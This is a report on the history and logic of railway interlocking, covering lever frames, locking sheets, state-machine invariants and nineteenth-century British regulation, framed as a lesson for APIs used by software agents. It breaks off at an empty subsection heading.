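# Railway interlocking and the design of APIs that refuse unsafe sequences

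## Points, signals, routes and state machines

A railway interlocking connects the points and signals of a junction so that they can move only in safe combinations and in a safe order. Network Rail, which owns and runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, defines it by its purpose, which is to prevent "the accidental setting up of conflicting routes" (*Interlocking*, 2016). North American railways define it by order. The US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) describes a manual interlocking as an arrangement of signals and signal appliances, worked from a machine and so interconnected that "their movements must succeed each other in proper sequence", and it uses the same phrase for an automatic interlocking, which has no operator. British railways began to install interlockings in the middle of the nineteenth century, and engineers have since rebuilt them using steel bars, relays and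 software.

In this report, a software agent is a program, driven by a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools. An API (application programming interface) is the set of operations that a system offers to other programs. Railway interlocking is relevant to both because a signalman at a row of levers and an agent using an API each issue commands one at a time, in a sequence that nobody has fixed beforehand, and some sequences would wreck the equipment.

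### One junction

Suppose a main line and a branch merge into a single track. The points are a pair of movable rails at the junction that connect the single track to either the main line or the branch. North American railways call them a switch. The lever that moves them has two positions, normal (back in the row) and reversed (pulled). In this example, normal connects the main line and reversed connects the branch.

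A signal stands on each track leading into the junction, with signal 1 on the main line and signal 2 on the branch. A signal shows a driver either an order to stop or permission to proceed, and to "clear" a signal is to give that permission. According to Pachl's *Railway Signalling Principles* (2021), the normal position of any signal that protects points is stop, so the signalman has to give each train permission separately.

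A route is a path from one signal to the next, together with the position that each set of points on it must have. The route from signal 1 needs the points normal, and the route from signal 2 needs them reversed. These routes conflict because two trains could meet on the single track if both were open at once. The eCFR definition of conflicting routes covers routes that oppose, converge or intersect, and the junction so far has only converging routes. A third signal, facing the other way on the single track, adds an opposing pair, since a train leaving for the main line and a train arriving from it would use the same rails.

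The routes from signals 1 and 2 need the points in opposite positions, so whichever route holds the points automatically excludes the other, as Pachl notes. The two opposing routes both need the points in the normal position, so the points can't keep them from being set together, and the designer has to provide a special lock between the routes themselves. The same applies where two tracks cross on the level with no movable parts.

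### Why the driver depends on the signalman

A train driver cannot steer. The points determine where the train goes, and someone else sets them. The driver also cannot rely on stopping in time. Pachl puts the friction between steel wheel and steel rail at about an eighth of that for road vehicles, which reduces the maximum braking force for a given weight in the same proportion.

A vehicle travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. For example, a train travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and slowing by half a metre per second every second needs a minute and 900 metres to stop. A road vehicle with eight times the braking rate would stop from the same speed in about 113 metres. Few train drivers can see 900 metres of clear track ahead at every curve, cutting and bridge, and none can at night.

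The driver has to know about a stop signal before it comes into view. Except on slow lines, railways give a warning at braking distance before the signal, either with a separate "distant" signal or with a caution indication on the previous one. Past that point, the train can't stop before the signal, so if the signalman changes it from clear to stop, the driver will see the change but still run through the junction. US regulations in the eCFR define stopping distance on a stretch of line as the longest distance any train running there at its maximum authorized speed would need to stop under full service braking.

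Trains can avoid this dependence on signals only by going slowly. US rules define "restricted speed" as one that lets a train stop within half the range of vision, and never above 20 miles an hour. The rule uses half because the obstacle may be another train coming the other way, and two trains that each stop within half the distance between them will not meet. At 20 miles an hour and the braking rate assumed above, a train needs about 80 metres to stop, so its driver must be able to see 160 metres ahead. This is workable in a yard, but on a main line it would defeat most of the purpose of a railway, so trains there rely on signals that their drivers cannot check.

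### Prohibited, detected, impossible

Suppose now that the signalman has cleared signal 1 for an express and, distracted, reaches for the lever of signal 2. The railway can have a rule against pulling it. It can fit a device that detects the conflict and rings a bell. Or its engineers can build the frame so that the lever will not move. In other words the dangerous act can be prohibited, detected or impossible. ("Detection" also has a narrower railway meaning, proof that points have actually reached the position the signalman commanded.)

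A prohibition is cheap, but it works only as long as the signalman knows the rule, remembers it and attends to it every time, even when distracted. Pachl's example is flank protection, which keeps vehicles on adjoining tracks from running into the side of a route set for a train. Some railways provide it with an operating rule that forbids staff to shunt or store wagons on certain tracks while the route is set. Pachl calls this "not very efficient" and would use it only where no device is available.

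A warning removes the need to remember, but someone must still respond to it in time, and a train's long braking distance makes that harder. A bell that rings once both signals are clear rings too late to prevent the signalman's error, and he cannot undo it if either train has already passed its last warning signal.

Making the act impossible removes both dependencies. The idea is familiar outside railways. The guide *What Is Mistake-Proofing?* describes filing cabinets in which opening one drawer locks the others, so that no one has to read a label to avoid tipping the cabinet over by opening two at once. *MIL-STD-882C*, a US military standard of 1993, ranks the options for dealing with a hazard: design for minimum risk, then safety devices, then warning devices, then procedures and training. An interlocking is second best by that ranking because it guards against the hazard but leaves it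 in place, whereas a bridge carrying one track over the other would remove the intersecting routes altogether.

*A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction* (Wan and Bolton, 2021) explains when preventing an error requires an interlock and when a simpler block is enough. It uses three terms from the design theorist Donald Norman. An interlock forces operations into a proper sequence, a lock-in keeps someone from leaving an operation too early, and a lockout bars a particular dangerous action or place. The paper compares the actions in the correct task with those in the error. If the error contains an action that the correct task never uses, a lockout of that action is enough. If every action in the error also belongs to the correct task, only an interlock will work, because the two differ only in order and context. The junction needs an interlock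 for this reason. The signalman must move the points and clear signal 2 for a branch train, so taking away either lever is not a solution, but these actions become dangerous in the wrong order or while signal 1 is clear.

In the same paper, Wan and Bolton rank interlocks as the most restrictive of the three and recommend the least restrictive measure that works, since each restriction also limits how people can improvise in situations the designers did not foresee. They checked the method against only two known cases of mistake-proofing, but railway practice supports their concern. When signalling equipment fails and a signal will not clear, trains still have to move, and Pachl lists a written or verbal instruction to pass a signal at stop under special conditions as an ordinary form of authority. The railway then relies again on prohibition, with a person following a procedure and no apparatus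 to stop a mistake.

Interlocking has a second limit. It makes it impossible for the signalman to clear conflicting signals, but it does not physically prevent a driver from passing a signal at stop. The driver still has to obey the signal. According to Pachl, a stop signal therefore gives adequate flank protection only against movements that have a driver. Against a wagon that might roll away by itself, the railway needs points set to turn it aside or a derailer, a device that throws it off the rails before it reaches the route.

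The federal criteria for processor-based systems in the eCFR require the system to operate safely "even in the absence of prescribed operator actions or procedures", which rules out a design that is safe only if the signalman remembers a step. Under the criteria's closed loop principle, the system must also verify that every condition for a permissive state is present, both before it enters that state and for as long as the state lasts. The regulation contrasts this with a design that gives permission so long as it has detected no failure. If a wire breaks or a message goes missing, that design may detect no fault and leave the signal clear, while a closed-loop design can no longer verify the conditions and returns the signal to stop. Engineers call equipment fail-safe when a fault produces the most restrictive state.

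The British rail regulator, the ORR, notes that signalling engineers have tried since Victorian times to eliminate or mitigate operators' errors, but that fallible people still design, install, test and repair the systems. Interlocking moves part of the risk from the signalman to the designers, who have time to check their work.

### States, refused inputs and invariants

Checking an interlocking requires an exact description of what it will and will not do, and a state machine is a simple way to give one. *State machines*, MIT lecture notes by Abel, Chapman and Demaine (2024), defines a state machine by a collection of states, a specified initial state and, for each state, a list of possible transitions to other states. A state is reachable if some sequence of transitions leads to it from the initial state. An invariant is a property that is true of every reachable state.

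If we ignore the points, signals 1 and 2 can each be at stop or clear, which gives four combinations. Both signals start at stop. The signalman has four possible inputs: clear signal 1, clear signal 2, put signal 1 to stop, and put signal 2 to stop. The machine accepts an input to clear one signal only while the other is at stop. If signal 1 is clear and the signalman tries to clear signal 2, the present state has no transition for that input, so the machine refuses it and stays as it is. On a lever frame, the lever for signal 2 will not move.

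The invariant is that at most one signal is clear. Proving this takes only two checks, even though there are infinitely many sequences of lever movements. First, the property holds in the initial state, where neither signal is clear. Second, no accepted input can break it, because putting a signal to stop never adds a clear signal, and a signal can be cleared only when the other is at stop. By induction on the number of steps, the property always holds. Abel and colleagues call a property that no transition can break a "preserved predicate", and their invariant principle is that a preserved predicate which is true at the start is an invariant.

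Now put the points back. There are eight combinations, and the rules are these. Signal 1 may clear only with the points normal, and signal 2 only with them reversed. The points may move only while both signals are at stop. Putting a signal to stop is always allowed. Starting with the points normal and both signals at stop, the signalman can reach four states:

| Present state | Clear signal 1 | Clear signal 2 | Move the points | Put signals to stop |
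|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points normal, both at stop | signal 1 clears | refused | points go to reversed | no change |
| Points normal, signal 1 clear | no change | refused | refused | signal 1 goes to stop |
| Points reversed, both at stop | refused | signal 2 clears | points go to normal | no change |
| Points reversed, signal 2 clear | refused | no change | refused | signal 2 goes to stop |

This table already implies the "proper sequence" of the American definition, although none of the rules specifies a sequence. To get from a clear signal 1 to a clear signal 2, the signalman must set signal 1 to stop, then reverse the points, then clear signal 2. No other order is possible because the equipment moves one piece at a time and the machine has no transition into an unsafe combination.

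None of the table's rules makes signal 2 depend directly on signal 1; the points prevent both from being clear at once. "At most one signal is clear" is still an invariant, as the four rows show, but it is no longer a preserved predicate. If the points were reversed with signal 1 clear, the property would hold, but the rules would let the signalman clear signal 2 and break it. The machine can never reach that state, but a proof that looks only at single steps cannot rule it out from this property alone. The remedy is to prove something stronger: signal 1 is clear only if the points are normal, and signal 2 is clear only if they are reversed. This holds at the start and every accepted input preserves it. Since the points cannot be both normal and reversed, it follows that at most one signal is clear. Abel and colleagues call choosing the right invariant "a bit of an art".

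An invariant of this kind is not enough, because a frame with all its levers welded in place would satisfy it and no train could move. An interlocking's specification must therefore state which inputs to accept as well as which to refuse. Each refusal without a good reason also increases the pressure to bypass others.

Another, simpler defect is that the table doesn't include the train's position. A signalman can clear signal 1 for an express, return it to stop when the express is 200 metres away, and then move the points in front of the train or even beneath it. The machine accepts each of these inputs, and the invariant holds at every step because it only relates signals to points.

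## The first interlocking frames and the law that required them, 1843 to 1889

Although the four-row table leaves out the train, no railway of the 1830s could have enforced it. In *On the Fixed Signals of Railways* (1874), the engineer Rapier lists the Stockton and Darlington and the Liverpool and Manchester among the lines that opened with no fixed signals. When railways put up signals, a man usually worked each one at its post and moved the points by hand where they lay.

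In 1846 a pointsman at the junction of the Hawick branch with the Edinburgh to Berwick line had to walk about 50 yards from his box to each of two signals, many times a day. He rigged up a wire, with a few of the iron chairs that hold rails as a counterweight, so that he could clear either signal from the box. Railways soon worked signals this way at 250 yards and later at well over 1,000. *Principles of Interlocking* (Calvert, 2004) gives the same reason, saving labour, for bringing the levers of a whole junction together.

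Grouping the levers away from the points removed a natural safeguard. A man standing at a set of points can see whether they fit against the rail and whether a train is on them, but a man at a row of levers some distance away can see neither and can easily pull the wrong lever. The Railroad Gazette's *A Historical Sketch of Railroad Signaling* (1894) attributes many fatal collisions to signalmen who set up conflicting signals and points from these levers.

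### From stirrups to plates

Charles Hutton Gregory, of the Croydon Railway, made the first attempt at a remedy in 1843, at Bricklayers' Arms Junction in south London. He brought the chains from all the signals to a frame of stirrups, which the signalman pressed down with his foot. Pressing one stirrup moved a linkage that blocked the stirrups of any conflicting signals. Gravity returned a signal to stop when he lifted his foot, so he could not leave one clear by forgetting it. The levers for the points stood on the same platform, and according to Rapier the signalman worked them by hand, but no lock connected them to the stirrups.

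Gregory had in effect built the first state machine from the previous section, which has two signals and no points. The signalman could still clear the main line signal while the points were set for the branch, or move the points under a train that had a clear signal.

The first lock between points and signals came from an error at East Retford in 1852, when someone cleared a signal for a train to start while the facing points ahead of it were still open. At facing points the track divides ahead of the train, so their position decides which way it goes. These points lay close to the signal post. The railway's staff fixed a flat bar to the nearer point rail, so that it slid past the foot of the post as the points moved, and lengthened the rod that worked the signal to reach the bar. The bar had one hole, which lay under the rod when the points were set for the main line, letting the rod pass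 through and clear the signal. If the points were set the other way, the rod met solid metal. Once through the hole, the rod also pinned the bar, so nobody could move the points until the signal had gone back to stop.

This protected one signal and one set of points. Pierre-Auguste Vignier, an engineer of the Chemins de fer de l'Ouest in France, applied the same idea to the levers, and his company installed the mechanism at four junctions in 1855. The levers moved rods through holes just beneath the cabin floor, and a lever could not move unless the hole for its rod was in the right place.

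John Saxby, of the London and Brighton line, took a different approach in 1856. He set the levers for points and signals in one row, and when the signalman pulled a points lever, the signals for that route moved at the same time. John Hawkshaw had already coupled signals to points in 1838, when he designed a disc signal for the Manchester and Bolton Railway that turned with the movable rails, and one handle worked both. Coupling is attractive because the signal should always agree with the points and the signalman has only one thing to do.

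In practice it failed, because sometimes the signal moved and the points did not, or the other way round. Rapier therefore distinguishes "connected" from "interlocked". Points and signals are connected when they are coupled and move together. They are interlocked when a signal cannot begin to clear until the points have finished moving, and the points cannot begin to move until every signal concerned is fully at stop. By these definitions, Saxby's 1856 frame was connected, while the bar at East Retford was an interlocking.

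The next step in Britain came from Colonel William Yolland, a military engineer who inspected railways for the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for them. In 1859 he refused to approve the arrangements at Willesden Junction until the railway interlocked the points with the signals. Austin Chambers met the demand with a frame built by the signal makers Stevens and Sons. He kept the stirrups for the signals and added a metal plate to each points lever, which slid under the stirrups when the lever moved. The plate had a hole beneath the stirrup of each signal that agreed with that position of the points and was solid beneath the others.

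Applied to the junction in the previous section, with signal 1 for the main line and signal 2 for the branch, the frame worked as follows:

1. With the points normal, the hole lies under stirrup 1 and solid plate lies under stirrup 2. The signalman can clear signal 1 and cannot clear signal 2.
2. When he presses stirrup 1, its leg passes through the hole and holds the plate. The plate holds the points lever.
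3. To let in a branch train he must first release stirrup 1, which returns signal 1 to stop and frees the plate.
4. He can then pull the points lever. The plate slides along, so that solid metal lies under stirrup 1 and a hole lies under stirrup 2.
5. Only now can he press stirrup 2.

These steps implement the four-row table mechanically. The Science Museum Group's *Model of Chambers' Signal Interlocking Frame* describes the same behaviour in the version Chambers patented in 1860, in which the main and branch signals stay locked until the points are correct and the signalman cannot lower conflicting signals together.

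Saxby's frame of 1856 could not enforce this order because a single command moved the points and the signal together. The signal began to clear while the points were still travelling, and it could clear even if the rod to the points broke. Gregory's frame had separate commands, but its lock covered only the signals. Enforcing the order requires separate commands for points and signal, and a part that holds back the signal command until the points command is complete. The devices at East Retford and Willesden had both, and so did Vignier's frame, as Calvert describes it.

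Chambers's first frame did not lock the distant signals. When a signal depended on ten or twelve sets of points, the stirrup had to pass their plates one after another, and it could move a considerable way before the last plate stopped it. The plates also moved with the levers, whereas the bar at East Retford had moved with the points themselves. If a rod broke between lever and points, the plate would still slide across and free the signal. Rapier's recommendations of 1874 include separate detector bolts to check that the points are fully set.

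Later makers replaced the plates with sliding bars and then with notched blades called tappets. They also locked a lever's catch instead of the lever itself, and arranged for each lever to lock others at the start of its stroke and free them at the end.

### Who was first

Which interlocking came first depends on what one counts. The Railroad Gazette credits Gregory with the first attempt at an interlocking machine, in "about" 1843. Rapier places the first interlocking of points with signals at East Retford, and describes the Willesden frame of 1859 as "believed to be the first of the kind". Calvert reports that historians generally credit Saxby's 1856 installation, but notes that it worked on a different principle and calls Willesden the first in the modern sense. He also dates Vignier's frame to 1855 and compares it with Chambers's, so the modern principle was probably in use in France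 four years before Willesden.

The accounts also differ on smaller points. Calvert places Saxby's first frame at "Keyham Junction in Brighton" in one passage and at Bricklayers' Arms in another. He says Chambers cooperated with Stevens and Sons at Willesden, while Rapier, writing fifteen years after the event, says that Yolland suggested the interlocking and that Chambers and Stevens and Sons raced each other to produce the fittings. Rapier was closer to the events, but he had designed a locking frame himself and knew the rival makers, so he was not a disinterested witness.

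### Is it the oldest?

These frames were not the first machines to enforce an order of operations. Striking clocks have done so since the fourteenth century. In many of them, a wheel with unevenly spaced notches controls how many times the hammer strikes, from one to twelve. But nobody gives the clock a command at each hour, so it has nothing to refuse. The Jacquard loom, from the first years of the nineteenth century, is a closer case because a weaver operates it. A chain of punched cards determines which threads rise at each pass of the shuttle, and each press of the treadle brings up the next card. That press is the weaver's only command, so no command can come out of order.

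An ordinary lock opens only with the right key, and a padlock with lettered rings opens only with the right combination. The rings can turn in any order, though, because only their final position matters. On some old puzzle padlocks, the user had to move hidden catches in a fixed order, but these were curiosities, and probably few people depended on them.

Two other devices are harder to dismiss. The gates of a canal lock will not open until the water on both sides is level, so a boatman cannot open the upper gates before he has filled the chamber. This is a side effect of water pressure, which does not stop him from opening the sluices at both ends and letting the water run through. A flintlock gun at half cock will not fire when someone pulls the trigger, because a deep notch holds the hammer until he draws it fully back. The notch is a deliberate and common way to make one action wait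 for another, and it is much older than the signalman's frame, but it governs only one fixed sequence inside one mechanism. The frame lets a signalman operate many separate pieces of equipment in whatever order traffic requires, and blocks only the operations that the present state makes dangerous.

Railway interlocking is probably the oldest widely used apparatus that blocks commands a human operator gives in the wrong order, if "commands" means choices among several possible next actions.

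### Inspectors without the power to compel

Yolland could insist at Willesden because a railway needed the Board of Trade's approval before it opened new works to passengers. James Allport, manager of the Midland Railway, told a Commons committee in 1870 that he entirely disagreed with the inspectors about interlocking. He said his company had resisted interlocking and gave way because the Board would not let it open a line otherwise. By 1873 the Board would not approve any new line without interlocked points and signals.

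The Board of Trade had no such power over lines already open. When a member asked about imposing safer methods on the companies, the Board's President, Chichester Fortescue, replied that it did not have the power, according to *Railway Accidents Question* in Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. The Board could not always get information from the companies either. In July 1869 a minister told the Commons that about two-fifths of them had not answered a Board circular about the block system, a separate safeguard that allows only one train at a time on each length of line.

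The inspectors therefore relied on publicity. They investigated accidents, stated in their reports what would have prevented each one, and left Parliament and the newspapers to draw the conclusion. Hansard's *Railway Accidents Resolution* (1873) shows how Sir Henry Selwin-Ibbetson used the reports in moving that the government take powers to compel the companies:

| Year | Train accidents investigated | Attributed to the lack of interlocking |
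|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 122 | 60 |
| 1871 | 159 | 53 |
| 1872 | 221 | 42 |

The proportion fell from about a half to about a fifth. Over the same years more railways were installing frames, though the inspectors were also examining more accidents. The inspectors who judged the causes had long recommended interlocking, which may have influenced their findings. Captain Henry Tyler, another inspector, counted only the worst accidents between 1867 and 1872 that interlocking would have prevented. He found 26, which had killed 18 people and injured 403.

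In August 1873 Parliament required railway companies to report on their own signalling. On the form in the Irish Statute Book's *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, & C.) 1873*, each company had to give the number of places where another line, a siding or a crossover joined or crossed a passenger line, and the number where it had and had not met the inspectors' usual requirements. One pair of columns is for the interlocking of signal and point levers. The Act required companies to disclose any shortfalls but not to install anything.

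### What the companies objected to

Selwin-Ibbetson thought that expense was the companies' "real practical objection", and Rapier tried to estimate it. He allowed £25 a lever, including the signal box and the telegraph instruments for the block system. For fourteen companies with 10,160 miles of line, he estimated 97,000 levers and a total of about £2.4 million, or 0.6 per cent of what the railways had cost to build. Attendance and maintenance would add about £929,000 a year. He subtracted half the annual cost of accidents from this, leaving £336,000, or 0.8 per cent of the companies' receipts.

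The weak part of Rapier's calculation is the cost of accidents. The companies had paid £430,700 a year in compensation, and Rapier raised this to £1.18 million by assuming an equal loss of railway property and adding percentages for delay and legal expenses. Counting only half the recorded compensation would leave a net cost of about £713,000, or 1.7 per cent of receipts. That is double the figure Rapier called insignificant, but still a small share of receipts.

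A second objection was that if the Board of Trade dictated the equipment and an accident followed, the public could not tell whether the Board or the company was at fault, and it would seem unfair to make the company pay. Mr Lea, the member for Kidderminster, made this argument in the 1873 debate to support buying out the railways. Tyler, who wanted interlocking everywhere, had himself warned that dual management would be "destructive of efficiency". Selwin-Ibbetson replied that the government would take on no more responsibility than it already had for new lines. Some directors were offended. Sir Edward Watkin, addressing the South Eastern's shareholders, dismissed the inspectors as military engineers "who never earned a shilling in their lives by commercial enterprise".

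Companies also objected that interlocking would make signalmen careless, since a man who knows the frame will stop him has less reason to think before he pulls a lever. Rapier makes the same argument about drivers and a different device, a whistle or bell on the engine that would sound at a danger signal. He argued that drivers would stop looking out for the visible signals and take silence to mean the line was clear. If the device failed, it would stay silent and the driver would go on.

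The objection is much weaker against a sound interlocking frame, because a careless signalman who pulls the wrong lever finds that it will not move, while a careless driver who misses a warning runs into danger. After a collision at Kirtlebridge on the Caledonian Railway killed 11 people in 1872, Tyler replied that station staff doing rough and varied work must be expected to make such mistakes, and that "a simple means exists of rendering such mistakes impossible or harmless". The objection also assumes that men without the frame would be careful enough, but the accidents in the inspectors' reports had happened to men without it. Tyler had noted in his report for 1871 that when staff cannot do railway work within the regulations, they do it anyway and the regulations fall into disuse.

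The objection still applies when a lock is missing or worn and the signalman does not know it. Rapier reports that after a few years' use the early frames had worn so much that levers "were frequently imperfectly locked", and that signalmen, who had great leverage over the small parts below the floor, often broke them by force. Staff also took the locks out at busy times such as races and fairs, so a man who had come to depend on the frame worked the heaviest traffic without its protection. Rapier recommended that this practice be "not only prohibited but prevented". He also thought the frame still needed a good signalman, and held up as an example the Metropolitan Railway, where a candidate drilled for two hours a day for three months and then worked under supervision until he had gone fourteen clear days without help.

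### How far it spread without compulsion

Pressure from the inspectors achieved a good deal. One or two directors told Selwin-Ibbetson that an earlier debate, in 1871, had helped colleagues who wanted the new equipment but whose boards had refused it because of cost. According to Calvert, the London and North Western had about 13,000 levers by 1873. In 1882 the North Eastern had 6,109 levers in 386 interlockings, an average of just under 16 each.

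Rapier estimated how many levers each company needed by allowing five for every place where another track joined or crossed a passenger line. This gave 15,660 for the London and North Western and 11,995 for the North Eastern. By that estimate, the London and North Western had about five-sixths of the levers it needed in 1873, and the North Eastern had about half in 1882. The rule is crude and the counts may not cover quite the same equipment, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a company's willingness mattered as much as its traffic. Greenwich Industrial History (2020), a local history site, also says that many railways put off the expense until legislation forced them to act.

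Interlocking spread more slowly abroad. The first interlocking machine in the United States was a Saxby and Farmer frame imported in 1870 for a junction at Trenton, New Jersey. Calvert's comparison with the North Eastern implies that the United States had only some 1,500 to 2,000 levers in 1885, and Canada had none.

### Armagh and the Act of 1889

On 12 June 1889 a crowded excursion train carrying a Sunday school outing stalled on a steep gradient outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew decided to divide it and take the front part on first. The train had a continuous brake, one that worked on every carriage from the engine, but it held only while connected to the engine. Uncoupling the rear carriages released their brakes, leaving only a handbrake and some stones under the wheels to hold them. They rolled back down the hill and struck a following train, killing about 80 people.

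The Armagh collision happened on open line. The railway had sent the second train out after a time interval, without knowing whether the first had cleared the line. The block system would have held the second train at the station, and a brake that applied itself when the first train parted would have held its carriages on the hill. An interlocking frame at Armagh station would have made no difference, because no signalman had set up conflicting routes or moved points out of order.

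Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act before the end of August. It empowered the Board of Trade to order any company to adopt the block system on its passenger lines, to interlock their points and signals, and to fit passenger trains with continuous brakes that applied themselves if the connection failed. The Board could set a deadline and allow exceptions. Selwin-Ibbetson had asked for powers over the same three matters sixteen years earlier. The block system and continuous brakes addressed what had gone wrong at Armagh, and interlocking became compulsory along with them.

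## How a lever frame makes conflicting routes impossible

Railways that had to interlock their points and signals could choose among several makers' frames, and many chose tappet locking, which James Deakin of Stevens and Sons invented in 1870. According to Calvert's *Principles of Interlocking*, Stevens levers made up nearly three-quarters of the North Eastern's total by 1882. *The Locking Plate* (New Zealand Railways Magazine, 1927) reports that tappet locking gradually displaced its competitors in New Zealand. Tappet locking is easy to work through by hand, because the rules for a junction are cut as notches in flat strips of iron.

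### Blades, bars and dogs

Each lever slides lengthwise a flat iron blade with V-shaped notches in its edges. Bars lie in troughs across the blades at right angles, and each bar can slide only along its own trough. Each bar carries dogs, small wedge-shaped locking pieces that fit the notches. Makers used several names for these parts, and blade, bar and dog are the plainest.

Suppose levers 1 and 2 work signals for conflicting routes, and one bar carries a dog for each. With both levers normal, dog 1 sits in a notch in blade 1, and dog 2 stands just clear of blade 2, opposite a notch. When the signalman pulls lever 1, four things follow:

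1. Blade 1 slides, and the sloping side of its notch pushes dog 1 out sideways.
2. Dog 1 takes the bar with it, and the bar pushes dog 2 into the notch in blade 2.
3. Dog 1 now rests against the solid edge of blade 1, so the bar cannot slide back.
4. Blade 2 cannot move, because it would have to push dog 2 out of its notch and the bar has nowhere to go.

If the signalman pulls lever 2 first, blade 2's notch moves away and leaves solid metal opposite dog 2. Lever 1 then cannot move, because blade 1 would have to push dog 1 out and drive dog 2 into that metal. Reid's 1889 US patent, *Switch and signal interlocking apparatus*, describes both results. If the other blade has a notch in the right place, the bar moves and locks that blade. If not, the bar cannot move, and the lever the signalman is pulling stays locked.

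### What one lock rules out

Two levers have four combinations of positions, and a simple lock rules out one of them. Calvert writes locks in a French notation in which 2N/1N means that lever 2, while normal, locks lever 1 normal. There are three relations to consider:

| Lock | Reciprocal | Combination ruled out | Where it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2N/1N | 1R/2R | 1 reversed, 2 normal | 1 is a distant signal, 2 the stop signal it gives warning of |
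| 2R/1N | 1R/2N | both reversed | 1 and 2 are signals for conflicting routes |
| 1N/2R | 2N/1R | both normal | seldom needed, since all levers can usually be normal together |

The reciprocal comes from exchanging the two halves, keeping each number with its letter, and then changing both letters. Exchanging only the numbers and then changing the letters would turn 2R/1N into 1N/2R, which is a different lock.

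The reciprocal always exists because the two expressions describe the same forbidden combination. The signalman could reach "both reversed" by pulling either lever 1 or lever 2 last, and the lock has to stop him either way. For the distant signal, the reciprocal means that once lever 1 is reversed, lever 2 cannot go back. Engineers call this back-locking. Calvert says it guarantees that a clear distant signal cannot be followed by a signal at stop. This holds for the signals at any one moment, but it does not protect a driver who has already passed the distant signal.

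The position of a notch determines which combination of lever positions the lock prevents. To keep two signals from being clear together, the fitter cuts the notch in blade 2 so that it lines up with the dog when lever 2 is normal. To keep the distant signal from being cleared before the stop signal, the fitter cuts the notch so that it lines up with the dog when lever 2 is reversed.

If a fitter cuts one notch too many, the frame can still pass half its test. *Testing of Mechanically Interlocked Lever Frames* (Taylor, 1954), a paper to British signal engineers, describes a frame in which lever 1 should lock lever 2 normal, but blade 2 has an extra notch that comes opposite the dog when lever 2 is reversed. If the tester pulls 1, finds 2 locked and stops there, he will pass the frame. If he then puts 1 back, pulls 2 and tries 1, lever 1 moves because the dog enters the extra notch, and both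 signals are clear. Taylor says that people often thought the first half of the test was sufficient.

Where two tracks cross on the level, the signals have to lock one another directly. Calvert gives such a crossing four signals, one for each approach. Each of the six pairs of levers needs a lock, but three bars are enough. Lever 1 drives a bar with dogs for 2, 3 and 4, lever 2 drives one with dogs for 3 and 4, and lever 3 drives one with a dog for 4. Of the sixteen combinations of lever positions, the frame allows the five in which at most one signal is clear.

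### A junction with five levers

Calvert's next example is a junction like the one in the first section of this report, with all four of its signals. Signal 1 admits a train from the single track to the main line, and signal 2 admits one from the single track to the branch. Signals 3 and 4, which were numbered 1 and 2 earlier, admit trains to the single track from the main line and the branch respectively. Lever 5 works the points, which are normal for the main line and reversed for the branch.

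Only one signal may be clear at a time. Signals 1 and 3 need the points normal, and signals 2 and 4 need them reversed. The designer sets this out in a locking sheet, which lists for each lever what it locks when reversed:

| Lever reversed | Locks normal | Locks reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | |
| 4 | | 5 |

The sheet omits reciprocals because each lock implies its reciprocal. To enter each pair only once, Calvert compares signals only with higher-numbered signals and points only with higher-numbered points, and lists every lock between a signal and points under the signal. From the sheet, the designer draws a dog chart, a diagram of the blades, bars and dogs that the fitter follows to build the locking. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Mechanical locking required in accordance with locking sheet and dog chart* (1968) requires the locking to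 match the current sheet and chart.

The sheet has nine locks for ten pairs of levers. It leaves out the pair 3 and 4 because the points already prevent both from being pulled at once. The locks between 1 and 2, 1 and 4, and 2 and 3 are unnecessary for the same reason, and the remaining six produce the same behaviour without them.

Testers can't detect spare locks of this kind by pulling levers and can confirm that they exist only by inspecting the metal. With signal 1 clear, lever 4 will not move whether or not the fitter has installed the lock between levers 1 and 4, because lever 1 holds the points normal. Taylor advised marking such locks on the sheet before testing, to save time. They may still be useful if another lock wears out.

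Five levers with two positions each have 32 combinations, of which the locking sheet allows six. The table lists these six and the levers the signalman can move from each.

| Levers reversed | What this sets up | Levers that will move | Levers that will not |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | points for main line, all signals at stop | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4 |
| 1 | a train may go to the main line | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
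| 3 | a train may come from the main line | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 5 | points for branch, all signals at stop | 2, 4, 5 | 1, 3 |
| 2 and 5 | a train may go to the branch | 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 and 5 | a train may come from the branch | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |

From six combinations the signalman can attempt 30 single pulls. Ten succeed and the frame refuses 20.

Now suppose signal 1 is clear and the next train is for the branch. Levers 1, 2 and 5 all have to change, and three levers can be ordered in six ways. Two of these orders begin with lever 2 and two begin with lever 5, and lever 1 blocks all four. A fifth restores lever 1 and then tries lever 2, which will not move because the points are still normal. The only order left is to restore lever 1, reverse lever 5 and then reverse lever 2.

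As with the four-row table, that order follows from the combinations that the locking sheet forbids, and nobody wrote it down. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Locking, mechanical* (1968), obscures this a little because it describes levers connected so that their movements "must succeed each other in a predetermined order". The designer determines the forbidden combinations and may never have worked out the resulting order.

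Large frames are practical because the designer only has to go through the pairs of levers. A frame of 16 levers, about the average on the North Eastern Railway, has 120 pairs, compared with 65,536 combinations of lever positions and far more possible sequences.

The interlocking also leaves the signalman free wherever order does not matter. The five-lever frame allows only one path between any two combinations, unless he retraces his steps, because every route uses the same points. Howe, in *Reports of the Massachusetts commissioners to the exposition at Vienna, 1873*, describes a larger frame for a double-track junction. Once the signalman has cleared the up main line, the levers for the up branch stay locked until he closes that route and moves the points. Levers 6 to 9, which belong to the other direction, "do not interfere at all with the train in question", and he can use them as he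 likes.

A list of forbidden lever combinations cannot express every rule about order. British engineers sometimes wanted to make a signalman put his signals back after each train, so that the electrical controls on them would apply again to the next. They used sequential locking, in which lever 2 can leave normal only while lever 1 is normal, but can return at any time. All four combinations of the two levers are allowed, but with lever 1 reversed, the signalman can restore lever 2 and cannot pull it again until he has restored lever 1. The lock works in one direction only and has no reciprocal, so it needs a ramp or a spring-loaded dog that lets the blade pass one way. Taylor's test for it includes easing the catch down very slowly, to check that the spring moves the dog without help from the jolt of an ordinary pull.

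### Locks that depend on a third lever

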